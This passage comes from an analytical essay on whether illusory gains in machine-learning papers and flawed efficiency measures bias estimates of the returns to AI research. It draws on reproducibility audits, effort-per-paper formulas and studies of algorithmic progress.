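| GoogleNet | 41.1 | 33.9 | 45.2 |
| ResNet50 | 48.7 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| BN-Inception | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |

Switching from GoogleNet to ResNet50 adds 8 to 10 points without any new idea about metric learning. Many papers claimed improvements in the low single digits, so a difference in network could easily exceed the claimed gain.

Smaller differences also added up. Some papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their code used a more sophisticated one that helps prevent overfitting. A 2019 paper froze part of the network during training. According to a comment in its code, this adds 2 points on the bird images, but the paper does not mention it. Most papers also chose their settings by looking at results on the test images, which alone can inflate scores. Few gave confidence intervals.

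Musgrave and colleagues then tested a range of loss functions with the same BN-Inception network, batch size, image cropping and optimizer. An automated search chose the settings for each loss function, using only images outside the test set. Most of the methods, old and new, performed about the same, and the improvement over the years was "marginal at best".

The thoroughness of the search for settings probably mattered. Another group re-examined the field at the same time but tried only a few settings around those in the original papers. Musgrave and colleagues found that their wider search significantly reduced the differences between methods. If thoroughness did matter, a quick retest will tend to overstate the advantage of new methods whose inventors have already tuned them well.

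For this field s must have been low, but the study doesn't estimate it. Its experiments compare loss functions, while some of the papers had proposed combining several networks or generating artificial training images. Part of the rise in the reported accuracy of metric learning systems was also real, because researchers elsewhere in computer vision had built better networks. A metric learning paper that adopted one of these networks could report real progress but credit it to the wrong cause.

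### Recommender systems and fluid equations

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to giving a value for s. Recommender systems suggest films or products based on what people have liked before. The study looked at neural methods published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, and compared the 12 it could reproduce with simple older methods, such as recommending whatever similar users chose. The simple methods could beat 11 of the 12.

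As an estimate of s, this gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. Because the sample is so small, the usual 95% interval runs from under 1% to 38%. The estimate also does not cover the methods that could not be reproduced.

Physics has a similar problem. The partial differential equations that describe fluid flow are slow to solve on a computer, and many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that reported beating a standard numerical method and judged that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline.

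The 79% measures the share of claims that lack good evidence, so it does not imply that s is 21%. A gain over a weak baseline may still be real, since a network that is a thousand times faster than a poor solver may be ten times faster than a good one. The claims in the 16 articles with a fair baseline could also fail for other reasons, such as a lucky run.

McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread selective reporting. Some researchers publish only the tests where their method does well, which makes gains look larger. Some failed projects never become papers, so publication counts miss the effort that went into them.

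### Why the audits do not give a trend

These studies all suggest that illusory gains are common, and few people who have looked closely at the field would dispute that. The studies are much less useful for estimating s across machine learning as a whole.

Auditors tend to choose fields where they already suspect a problem. Musgrave and colleagues list earlier critiques of network pruning, information retrieval, recommender systems and image generation, but researchers have little reason to audit a field that seems healthy, or to publish an audit that finds no problem. The success of supervised finetuning in the reasoning retest suggests that s varies a lot between neighbouring methods. An average of s over audited fields is therefore likely to be too low for AI research as a whole.

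The audits also used different standards for a real gain. An optimizer passed only if it needed less data than AdamW, a recommender system only if it beat every simple method, and a reasoning model only if it improved by more than random variation could explain. There is no good way to put the resulting shares on one scale.

The most serious limitation is that each audit measures s at about one date. A constant share of illusory papers leaves the growth rate of research input unchanged, so the bias in r depends on whether s is rising or falling. A 2019 audit of recommender systems and a 2025 audit of optimizers can't be combined into a trend.

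Two studies follow many papers over time, and their results point in opposite directions. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. They estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They calculated this without rerunning any experiments, by applying two success rates from an earlier study to every year: 86% for papers with open code and data, and 33% for papers with open data alone. In 2014, 11% of papers had both and 57% had only data, which gives 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33, or 28%. In 2024 the shares were 64% and 27%, which gives an estimate of 64%.

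The estimate therefore had to rise as more researchers released their code, even if their comparisons had become less fair. The two success rates are also very uncertain, since they come from 7 and 15 papers.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers. The average number of mistakes found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at the NeurIPS conference, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at the ICLR conference. The NeurIPS rise remained when the checker saw only the first ten pages, so longer appendices do not explain it. Human experts agreed that 83% of the flagged mistakes they reviewed were real. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted.

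This is the better design of the two because it applies the same test to random samples from successive years. However, it measures mistakes in papers, not whether the published gains are real. More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics and formulas, and a method may work even if the paper describing it contains a wrong equation. An error-free paper may also report an illusory gain because it compares its method with an untuned baseline. More mistakes per paper could mean that authors are taking less care in general, in which case s has probably fallen too, but that is a guess.

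In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues also drew a random sample of 100 papers and compared the text of each with its code. In only 8% of the papers could their system find the code behind every result it traced. Repeating the audit on older papers would show whether documentation has improved, but not whether the gains are real.

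### A study that would measure the trend

A proper estimate would combine random sampling, as used by Bianchi and colleagues, with equal tuning, as used by Wen and colleagues. Researchers would draw a random sample from each year's papers in a field that claim an improvement, and retest every sampled paper in the same way. They would choose which result to check before running anything, as Salunkhe and colleagues did by picking the cheapest experiment that supports a paper's main claim.

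The retests would compare each new method with the best older method available when the paper appeared, giving both the same number of tuning runs and several random seeds. Older papers could fail against today's baselines simply because later research overtook them. Recording the fraction of each claimed gain that survives would be better than giving each paper a pass or a fail, since s could then be calculated for any passing standard.

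Old papers are hard to retest even with equal tuning, because their code often depends on software that no longer installs. Counting every broken program as an illusory gain would make s appear to have fallen over time even if it hadn't. Researchers need to either put papers whose code won't run in a separate category or rewrite the method from its description.

AI agents make such a study more practical, but the same agent would have to test the papers from every year. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their benchmark so that others can rebuild it each year from new papers. If each edition used a newer agent, the success rate would probably rise because the agent had improved. Using one agent for all years does not entirely solve the problem, because the agent may have seen more discussion of the older papers, and perhaps their code, during training.

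Researchers would need to retest about 390 papers from each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in s from 60% to 50% at the usual significance level. In its audit, SAI estimated the median cost of fully reproducing a paper at about $8,900, 机器之心 reports, so 780 papers would cost around $7 million at that price. The total could be higher, because 17 of the papers SAI audited would cost more than $100,000 each.

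Smaller experiments would reduce the cost. Salunkhe and colleagues limited each attempt to 96 hours on an H100 chip, which comes to $192 at their price of $2 an hour. Under that limit, twenty tuning runs for each of two methods would cost at most about $7,700 per paper in chip time, and much less for the many papers whose central claim needs only a few hours of computing.

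## How illusory papers change the estimated returns

Even a reliable yearly figure for the replication share would not be enough to correct an estimate of r. A retest shows whether a gain is real, but research input is effort, and a paper that fails the retest may have taken as much work as one that passes. The correction needs another quantity, *effort per paper* (q), the amount of research effort that went into one counted paper and was aimed at the kind of progress the forecaster measures.

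If M is the number of papers in a year, the true research input is

E = q · M

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates, so effort grows at g_M + g_q, where g_q is negative if effort per paper is falling. A forecaster who counts papers leaves out g_q:

estimated r = g_A / g_M

true r = g_A / (g_M + g_q)

The estimate is therefore 1 + g_q/g_M times the true value, so the error depends on how fast q grows relative to the count, not on the level of q. The same formula applies to unique authors if q is the effort per counted author. The formula takes g_A as given, although illusory gains could inflate g_A too.

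### The same formula for researchers' ability

The economists Ekerdt and Wu (2024) use this formula in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* to study how estimated returns change if the number of researchers rises while their average ability falls. The number of researchers replaces M, and their average ability replaces q.

They estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, or about 1.2% a year, compounded. The number of researchers grew by about 2.6% a year. If productivity grows at 1.5% a year, r is about 0.58 when every researcher counts equally and about 1.08 after correcting for ability. A slow decline in ability nearly doubles r because the number of researchers was also growing slowly.

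Nobody observes ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned about 8% less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that the people closest to leaving are less able than average. Pay among graduates also became more unequal as more people went to college, and the model attributes all of that change to less able people becoming graduates. Most of the estimated decline depends on this strong assumption. If other causes also affected pay inequality among graduates, the true fall in ability could be larger or smaller than 49%.

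A common adjustment does not solve the problem. Bloom and colleagues estimate the effective number of researchers in the US economy by dividing research spending by the average pay of male graduates. But if ability falls, average pay falls with it, and Ekerdt and Wu show that the result is then just a headcount, unadjusted for ability.

### A constant share of illusory papers

Suppose that 40% of a field's papers involve no useful effort, and that this is true every year. If the other papers each stand for one unit of effort, E = 0.6M, and the research term in the law of motion becomes

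θ · (0.6M)^λ = (θ · 0.6^λ) · M^λ

If effort is always 0.6 times the paper count, a forecaster who fits the law to the paper count will find a smaller θ than one who measures effort directly, because the fitted θ includes the factor 0.6^λ. Both will find the same λ, β and r, because papers and effort grow at the same rate. If papers double from 1,000 to 2,000, effort doubles from 600 to 1,200.

The result would be the same if 95% of the papers were worthless. High failure rates in some audits, such as the 11 out of 12 recommender systems that simple methods could beat, therefore do not by themselves imply that r is biased. They would matter for estimating how much progress another thousand careful researchers would make, because that depends on θ.

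### Falling effort per paper

If effort per paper falls, the paper count grows faster than effort, so the estimate of r is too low. The easiest way to see the size of the error is to count doublings.

In computer vision, the trend that Erdil and colleagues use implies that efficiency doubled 13.3 times in ten years, while their author count doubled about 9.2 times. The ratio of the two, r, is 1.45. If effort per author halved over the decade, total effort doubled only 8.2 times, and r is about 1.63.

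In linear programming, efficiency doubled 3.2 times in twenty years and the author count doubled 2.1 times, which gives an r of 1.51. If effort per author halved over the same period, total effort doubled only 1.1 times and r is about 2.9. Halving effort per author always cancels one doubling of the author count, so it changes r much more in a field where the count has doubled twice than in one where it has doubled nine times.

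The table applies two steady rates of decline to all four fields.

| Field | Estimate from author count | True r if q halves every 20 years | True r if q halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 7.2 | 25 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 2.9 | 32 |

The values of 25 and 32 are not credible estimates. If q halved every ten years in linear programming, effort would have grown by only about 0.3% a year, and the growth ratio is uninformative when its denominator is that close to zero. The values do show that publication counts are unreliable in a slow-growing field. A forecaster would have to know the trend in effort per author to within a percentage point or two a year, and nobody measures it that precisely.

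A given decline in q may be more likely in some fields than in others. Linear programming had no deep learning boom to attract newcomers, so its publishing habits may have changed less than those of computer vision. If so, q has changed least in linear programming, the field whose estimate is most sensitive to a change in q.

### How much effort per paper would have to rise

Effort per paper could also have risen, for example because reviewers now expect more experiments. The publication count would then have grown more slowly than effort, and the estimate of r would be too high.

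For the true r in computer vision to be below 1, effort must have grown faster than efficiency, which grew at 0.92 a year in logarithms. The number of authors grew at 0.64, so effort per author would have had to grow at about 0.29, or roughly 18-fold over ten years. Longer hours could not explain this increase, because a 40-hour work week would have had to grow to about 700 hours, more than the 168 in a week. The computing power behind each paper might have grown by that much, so whether r could be below 1 depends on whether a forecaster counts computing power as effort.

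This makes it hard to bring the central estimate for vision below 1 by arguing that papers have become more demanding. But the true value could still be below 1, since the 90% interval already extends down to 0.82.

The estimate of r for linear programming is much more sensitive to changes in effort per author. It would fall to 1 if effort per author grew by only 3.7% a year, slightly more than doubling in twenty years, and rise to 2.9 if effort per author halved over the same period. Either change could happen without anyone in the field noticing, so the author count gives almost no information about whether the true value is above or below 1.

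### Whether failed papers count as effort

One possible correction is to exclude illusory papers by counting only those that survive a retest. This gives a replication-weighted count, s · M, and an estimated r of g_A / (g_M + g_s). It assumes that q is proportional to s, meaning that each surviving paper represents the same amount of effort and failed papers represent none.

That describes an honest failure poorly. In Bloom and colleagues' accounting, a failed project lowers research productivity but leaves the number of researchers unchanged.

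The shortcuts that produce illusory gains may not save much work either. In many of the optimizer papers, tuning one more of AdamW's settings would have shown that much of the claimed speedup was illusory. The researchers skipped that step, but they still designed, programmed and tested a new method.

Deleting failures can also hide the effect that r should include. Suppose researchers in a field make 100 attempts a year and half succeed. Each success raises efficiency by 0.6%, so efficiency grows by 30% a year. The number of attempts grows by 20% a year, which makes the true r 1.5. After about three and a half years there are 200 attempts a year, but the easier ideas are gone and only a quarter succeed. The field still has 50 successes and 30% growth a year.

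A forecaster who counts all the attempts estimates r correctly. If the forecaster deletes the failures, 50 papers remain every year, so research input appears not to have grown at all and the estimated r is infinite. In this example, s fell from 50% to 25% because ideas got harder to find, which is the effect β measures, and not because anyone became careless.

The bias is smaller if successes also become less valuable. Suppose λ is 1, and a share h of the growing difficulty comes from successes becoming rarer, while the rest comes from successes becoming smaller. Deleting failures then gives an estimate of r/(1 − h). If h is one half, the estimate is twice the true value. If all the extra difficulty comes from smaller successes, deleting failures causes no bias, because s does not change.

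A count of successes is close to a measure of progress, so dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of that count gives little information about how much effort the progress took.

In principle, it is right to delete papers from the count if they were not aimed at the measured progress, such as vision papers on medical scans or papers written mainly to get published, because they contribute little to E in the formula.

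However, a retest cannot identify these irrelevant papers. A medical method may pass the retest even though it contributes nothing to g_A, while an attempt at a faster optimizer may fail. To remove irrelevant papers, a forecaster has to consider what each paper was for.

Partial credit is a reasonable compromise. If a failed paper stands for k times as much relevant effort as a surviving one, then

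q is proportional to s + k · (1 − s)

Suppose s falls from 60% to 30% over twenty years in linear programming. With k at 1, q does not change and r stays at 1.51. With k at 0, q halves and r is 2.9. With k at 0.5, which gives each failed paper half credit, q falls by about 19% and r is about 1.76, so most of the correction disappears. I expect k to be closer to 1 than to 0 for papers that propose a new method, because building one takes so much work, but no audit has measured it.

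Deleting illusory papers gives the correct growth rate in one situation, even though those papers took real work. Suppose that the number of projects in a field doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and that 30% succeed throughout. At first, researchers publish only the 300 successes. Later, they publish 600 successes and also present 600 failures as improvements. The number of papers quadruples while effort only doubles, and deleting the 600 illusory papers corrects the difference. Deletion works here because the success rate of *projects* stayed the same and only the habit of publishing failures changed. A forecaster would need data on the projects that never became papers to know that this had happened.

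One way to separate a decline in the quality of research from a rise in its difficulty is to compare people who work at the same time, since they face the same supply of undiscovered ideas. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) do this with US patents in the appendix to a later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. They group inventors by the decade of their first patent and adjust for the year each patent was granted. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s.

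Difficulty that affects everyone equally in a given year cannot explain that gap. Inexperience might explain it, because inventors who started later have had less practice by any given year. Ekerdt and Wu limit the comparison to the first ten years of each career, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. A similar comparison of new and established AI researchers would have the same weakness.

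### Waste that grows with the field

Effort per paper may depend on how large a field is as well as on the date. With ten times as many researchers, more of them may try nearly the same idea, and reviewers may know less about each paper they judge. A simple way to represent this is

E = M^(1−κ)

where κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly waste grows with the field. If κ is 0.1, ten times as many papers bring about eight times as much effort. Effort then grows at (1 − κ) · g_M, so

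estimated r = (1 − κ) · true r

With κ at 0.1, the true r is 1.61 in computer vision and 1.68 in linear programming. Both estimates are too low by 10%, so slow-growing fields are no longer especially sensitive. This is because waste grows less in them. Effort per author would have fallen by 47% in ten years in computer vision, where the author count rose almost 600-fold, but by only about 14% in twenty years in linear programming.

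Data on papers and efficiency are not enough to estimate κ. If M^(1−κ) replaces I in the law of motion, the exponent on M becomes λ(1 − κ), so the value estimated as λ is actually that product. An economist would probably attribute the low value to researchers duplicating one another's work.

Whether to correct for κ depends on why the waste occurs. If any research workforce of that size would waste as much, the uncorrected estimate is the right one for a forecast because it already includes the loss. If the waste comes from human publishing habits, which AI researchers might not repeat, the higher, corrected estimate could be more relevant.

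Ekerdt and Wu similarly distinguish falling researcher ability from duplication. In their model, average ability falls as the share of the labour force in research rises, and stops falling once the share is stable. That share rose from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. Losses from duplication depend on the number of researchers and continue for as long as that number grows. Ekerdt and Wu can separate the two effects because only falling ability changes the spread of researchers' pay.

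A publication count contains no comparable signal. But effort per paper could also fall only while a field is filling with newcomers and then level off. An estimate would then be too low only if it were based on the boom years.

### Random error in the count

The errors described so far move steadily in one direction. Counts also vary at random, for example because a database misses a conference one year. If this random error averages zero and is unrelated to true effort, it distorts the estimate of λ much more than the estimate of r.

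The problem arises when a forecaster has a long series and fits λ and β separately. In logarithms, the law of motion is approximately a linear regression:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I

If log I were the only variable on the right, random error worth 5% of its variance would lower the fitted λ by about 5%. But log A is also there, and the two usually rise together. Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, derives the effect of such errors in general. For two variables, only one of which contains error, the result reduces to

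fitted λ / true λ = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + n)

Here ρ is the correlation between log A and true log I, and n is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true log I.

Erdil and colleagues report a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and research input in the US data, so 1 − ρ² is about 0.051. The regression therefore estimates λ from only about 5% of the variance in research input, the part not shared with log A. If random error adds another 5%, it is as large as this usable variance, and the fitted λ is about half the true value.

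The loss could be much worse. The formula requires the correlation with *true* research input, but 0.974 is the correlation with measured input, which includes any measurement error. If 5% error lowered the correlation to 0.974, the true correlation was about 0.998, and the fitted λ would be only 7% of its true value.

The estimate of r changes little because β shrinks almost as much as λ. When the coefficient on research input misses part of that input's effect, the coefficient on the other variable, log A, absorbs it, which Abel calls *weight shifting*. The coefficient on log A is normally negative, −β, so absorbing a positive effect moves it towards zero. The growth rates of the two series hold r nearly fixed. When both grow steadily and ρ is 0.974, error worth 5% lowers λ by 49% and β by about 48%, so their ratio, r, falls by only 2.5%.

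The US estimates show the same pattern. Productivity fell in some years, so Erdil and colleagues could not use the simple regression and instead fitted a version of the law with random shocks. They estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. Excluding negative values of λ gave a median r of 0.25 and reduced the standard error of r from 17.4 to 0.06.

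Larger random errors affect the estimate of r. If the error had half the variance of true research input, the same calculation would underestimate r by about 20%.

Economists who study companies have a similar problem measuring capital. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) explains that random error in measuring an input shrinks that input's estimated effect on output. Plausible amounts of error can shift estimates of markups, the gap between a company's prices and its costs, by 5–15%. The direction of the shift depends on how the inputs are correlated, and error whose variance changes over time can also distort the estimated trend.

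A forecaster who cares only about whether r is above 1 can mostly ignore small random errors in a long series. These errors matter more for predicting the effect of a sudden jump in research effort, because that effect depends on λ. Ten times as much effort makes progress about 6.3 times as fast if λ is 0.8, but only about 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.4.

Random error distorts a growth rate more when the rate is calculated from only two dates. If the last author count in linear programming were 10% too high, the true growth ratio would be 1.62 instead of 1.51. The same error in computer vision would change the ratio only from 1.45 to 1.47, because the author count grew much more in that field.

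The table gives the direction of each error, with the true r that it would imply for two of the fields.

| What happens | Effect on the estimated r | True r, computer vision (estimate 1.45) | True r, linear programming (estimate 1.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illusory share and effort per paper stay constant | None | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| Effort per paper halves in 20 years | Too low | 1.53 | 2.9 |
| Effort per paper doubles in 20 years | Too high | 1.38 | 1.02 |
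| Waste grows with the field, κ = 0.1 | Too low by 10% | 1.61 | 1.68 |
| s halves in 20 years because ideas get harder, and the forecaster deletes the failures | Too high after the deletion (1.53 and 2.9) | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| Small random error in a long series | Slightly too low, with λ far too low | Close to 1.45 | Close to 1.51 |

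## Whether illusory gains also inflate measured progress

Because r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input, illusory gains make it too low if they inflate the paper count and too high if they inflate measured progress.

Whether illusory gains inflate measured progress depends on what a forecaster records from each paper. Suppose a paper reports that a new method labels 80% of a set of images correctly and an older one 70%, but the older one would have reached 79% with proper tuning. Nine of the ten points of reported improvement are illusory. The new system still scored 80%, so a forecaster who records only that score and the computation used to reach it can ignore the bad comparison. The main estimates of AI software efficiency use absolute scores, so weak baselines mostly affect the denominator of r, which is research effort, rather than the numerator, which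 is measured progress.

Absolute scores can still overstate progress. Researchers who use the same test for years may end up with methods that suit that test in particular. A team may train fifty versions of a model and publish the best, while the forecaster counts the computation for only one. Other models learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, whose training the forecaster usually leaves out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the computation. Counting only that 3% makes DistilBERT more than 30 times as efficient as its teacher, but anyone starting from nothing would have to train both models, using about 103% of the teacher's computation.

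It is less clear that tuning runs belong in the count. If later users can copy the best settings without repeating the tuning, the failed runs are part of research rather than training.

### Old tests and new images

The best-known check for overfitting to a test is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that vision researchers had used as a shared test for most of a decade. Recht and his co-authors collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test photographs.

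However, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If researchers had gradually fitted their methods to the old test, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, but they lost slightly less. Recht and co-authors concluded that the new photographs were probably just a little harder. This is reassuring about measured progress in vision up to 2019, because inflated scores make a growth rate wrong only if the inflation changes over time.

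More recent evidence from language models is less reassuring. In the retest of reasoning models, two that had improved on the 2024 AIME problems improved much less on the 2025 ones. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise a model for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real use, though it thinks this should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast progress.

### From scores to growth rates

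The measure most exposed to these problems takes the best published scores at face value. The forecaster picks a level of performance, finds the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and draws a line through those models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its main estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, applies it to models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that efficiency grew 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

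Every point on such a line is a record, so models with inflated scores or underestimated computation are more likely to appear on it. The line also has few points. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that is a 5-fold efficiency gain every month, or about 240-million-fold a year.

Statistical fits are less sensitive to a single outlier because they use every model in a dataset. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fits the ImageNet accuracy of published models as a function of training computation, the number of training images and the date. If later models do better than earlier ones with the same computation and data, the fit attributes the improvement to the date.

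Their fit multiplies the logarithm of computation by 0.154 and the number of years since 2012 by 0.159. A year of progress is therefore worth slightly more than one unit of log computation, and the time it takes progress to match a doubling of computation is

ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years

or about 8 months. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gives an average of about 9 months, which is where the 0.92 a year for computer vision comes from.

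Anything that improved scores over the years counts toward the effect of the date, including new ideas, more thorough tuning and any growing overfit to the test. The computation figures cover only the training of the published model. Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations of older models because they found the reported performance unreliable. This keeps other researchers' weak baselines out of the data, but it also means older methods don't benefit from later tuning.

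In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did the same for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measure performance by the *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. They estimate separately how fast models came to need fewer parameters and less data. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rates of the two efficiencies add. If parameter efficiency doubled every 12 months and data efficiency every 24, compute efficiency would double every 8.

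Ho and colleagues estimate an overall doubling time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they note that they never directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

A fit like this can be badly wrong even if every published score is right, because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that if laboratories with better algorithms choose to use less data, the fit underestimates how much data helps and attributes too much of the improvement to the date. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit, so a first-pass correction would make estimated progress about nine times slower.

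Whitfill does not put much weight on that figure, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also go the other way, if the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data. In a simulation where true progress is 45% a year, the fitted estimates range from 16.5% to 93%, even when algorithm quality and data are only moderately correlated.

Retraining the models avoids most of these problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI analysis, used this method and found that the number of operations needed to train a model to match AlexNet, a 2012 vision network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of popular vision models and counted the operations each needed before its five best guesses included the right answer for 79.1% of test images. The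 last and largest gain, from a model called EfficientNet, relied partly on training compute figures that its developers supplied.

Reruns also require judgement. Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate fall more smoothly during training for every model except AlexNet, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. They also calculate that training AlexNet for 62 passes through the data instead of 90 would have lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points but reduced the overall measured gain to 30-fold. The extra training is a mild form of the weak-baseline problem, because it made AlexNet look less efficient than it could have been.

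A 44-fold gain in seven years means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in the statistical fit. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. They estimate that the computation needed to label 88% of images correctly on the first guess halved every 0.67 months, while the computation needed to label 60% correctly halved every 7.7 months. But AlexNet's accuracy was about 63%, and their estimate for a target near that level is still less than half of 16 months. Inflated published scores could account for some of the remaining difference, but so could the choice of models or errors in estimating their computation.

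A rerun-style figure also agrees with the fits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every 9 months. But people who know the target in advance can tune their methods to it, so the figure may overstate progress on other tasks.

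| Measure | Source | Estimate | Growth (log, per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published scores, language | MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold a year | 2.8–4.1 |
| Statistical fit, language | Ho and colleagues | Doubles every 8 months | 1.04 |
| Statistical fit, vision | Erdil and Besiroglu | Doubles every 9 months | 0.92 |
| Models trained again, vision | Hernandez and Brown | Doubles every 16 months | 0.52 |

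The measures more exposed to inflated scores show faster growth, as one would expect if scores are inflated. But MIRI's estimate also covers more recent years than the others and includes improvements made after the main training run, so the table does not show how much of the difference in growth comes from inflation.

### Taking the innovations out again

Another way to test measured efficiency is to remove famous innovations from a modern model and see how much worse it gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a small Transformer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model encodes word order, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and the choice between common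 learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

They also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Multiplying the gains from each separate change gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. A forecaster who multiplies relative gains therefore exaggerates progress, even if each gain was reported accurately. Including published estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as better training data, raises the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

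Most of this shortfall need not come from false results. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the training budget for 2023 implied by the growth trend among notable models:

- The move from the LSTM to an early Transformer is worth a factor of 352.
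- A better balance between model size and training data is worth 3.7.
- Everything else they include is worth about 2.6.

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that comes from the first two changes, whose value depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the resulting growth at 2.1-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.83-fold. This makes the logarithmic growth rate 29% lower.

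This is much too uncertain to use as a correction. Epoch AI objects that the experiments are tiny and that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the original 22,000-fold. The ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the latest revision. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the measured gain is illusory, if any.

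Gundlach and colleagues show that measured growth depends on the baseline even when every score is accurate. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use a *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so growth relative to those is zero.

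Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the figure of zero, citing other research in which the advantage of a mixture of experts also grows with scale. But it accepts the main argument. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but only about every 13 months with computation fixed at 10^18 operations. On those figures, nearly half of the measured growth rate depended on larger training runs. The law of motion attributes all of the measured growth to research input, so r is too high even if no paper made a false claim.

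Other recent work suggests a larger numerator or a different makeup. Epoch AI's best guess for total software progress, including improvements after the main training run, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025. On what it calls a naive interpretation, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. If so, papers on optimizers and network designs contributed little to measured efficiency, which would barely change if many of their gains proved illusory.

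Better data could also inflate measured progress, however. Some newer datasets use a classifier to select text likely to improve a model's performance. If developers judge performance by the usual benchmarks, part of the gain may not extend beyond those benchmarks.

### When the two errors offset each other

In computer vision, r is 1.45 because efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and the number of authors at 0.64. If true efficiency growth was 20% below the measured rate, or about 0.74 a year, r falls to 1.16. If effort per author also halved over the ten years, research input grew at only about 0.57 a year, and r rises to about 1.30. The two errors would cancel, leaving r at 1.45, if true efficiency growth was about 11% below the measured rate.

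For r to fall to 1 with the author count unchanged, true growth would have to be 31% below the measured rate. Efficiency would then have doubled about 9.2 times in ten years instead of 13.3, and the published results would have overstated the gain from 2012 to 2022 about 18-fold. Recht and co-authors' results make it unlikely that overfitting caused an overstatement this large in vision. Uncounted computation could more easily have caused it, but only if the total computation behind a published model, including tuning, had grown 18 times as much as the computation for its final training run.

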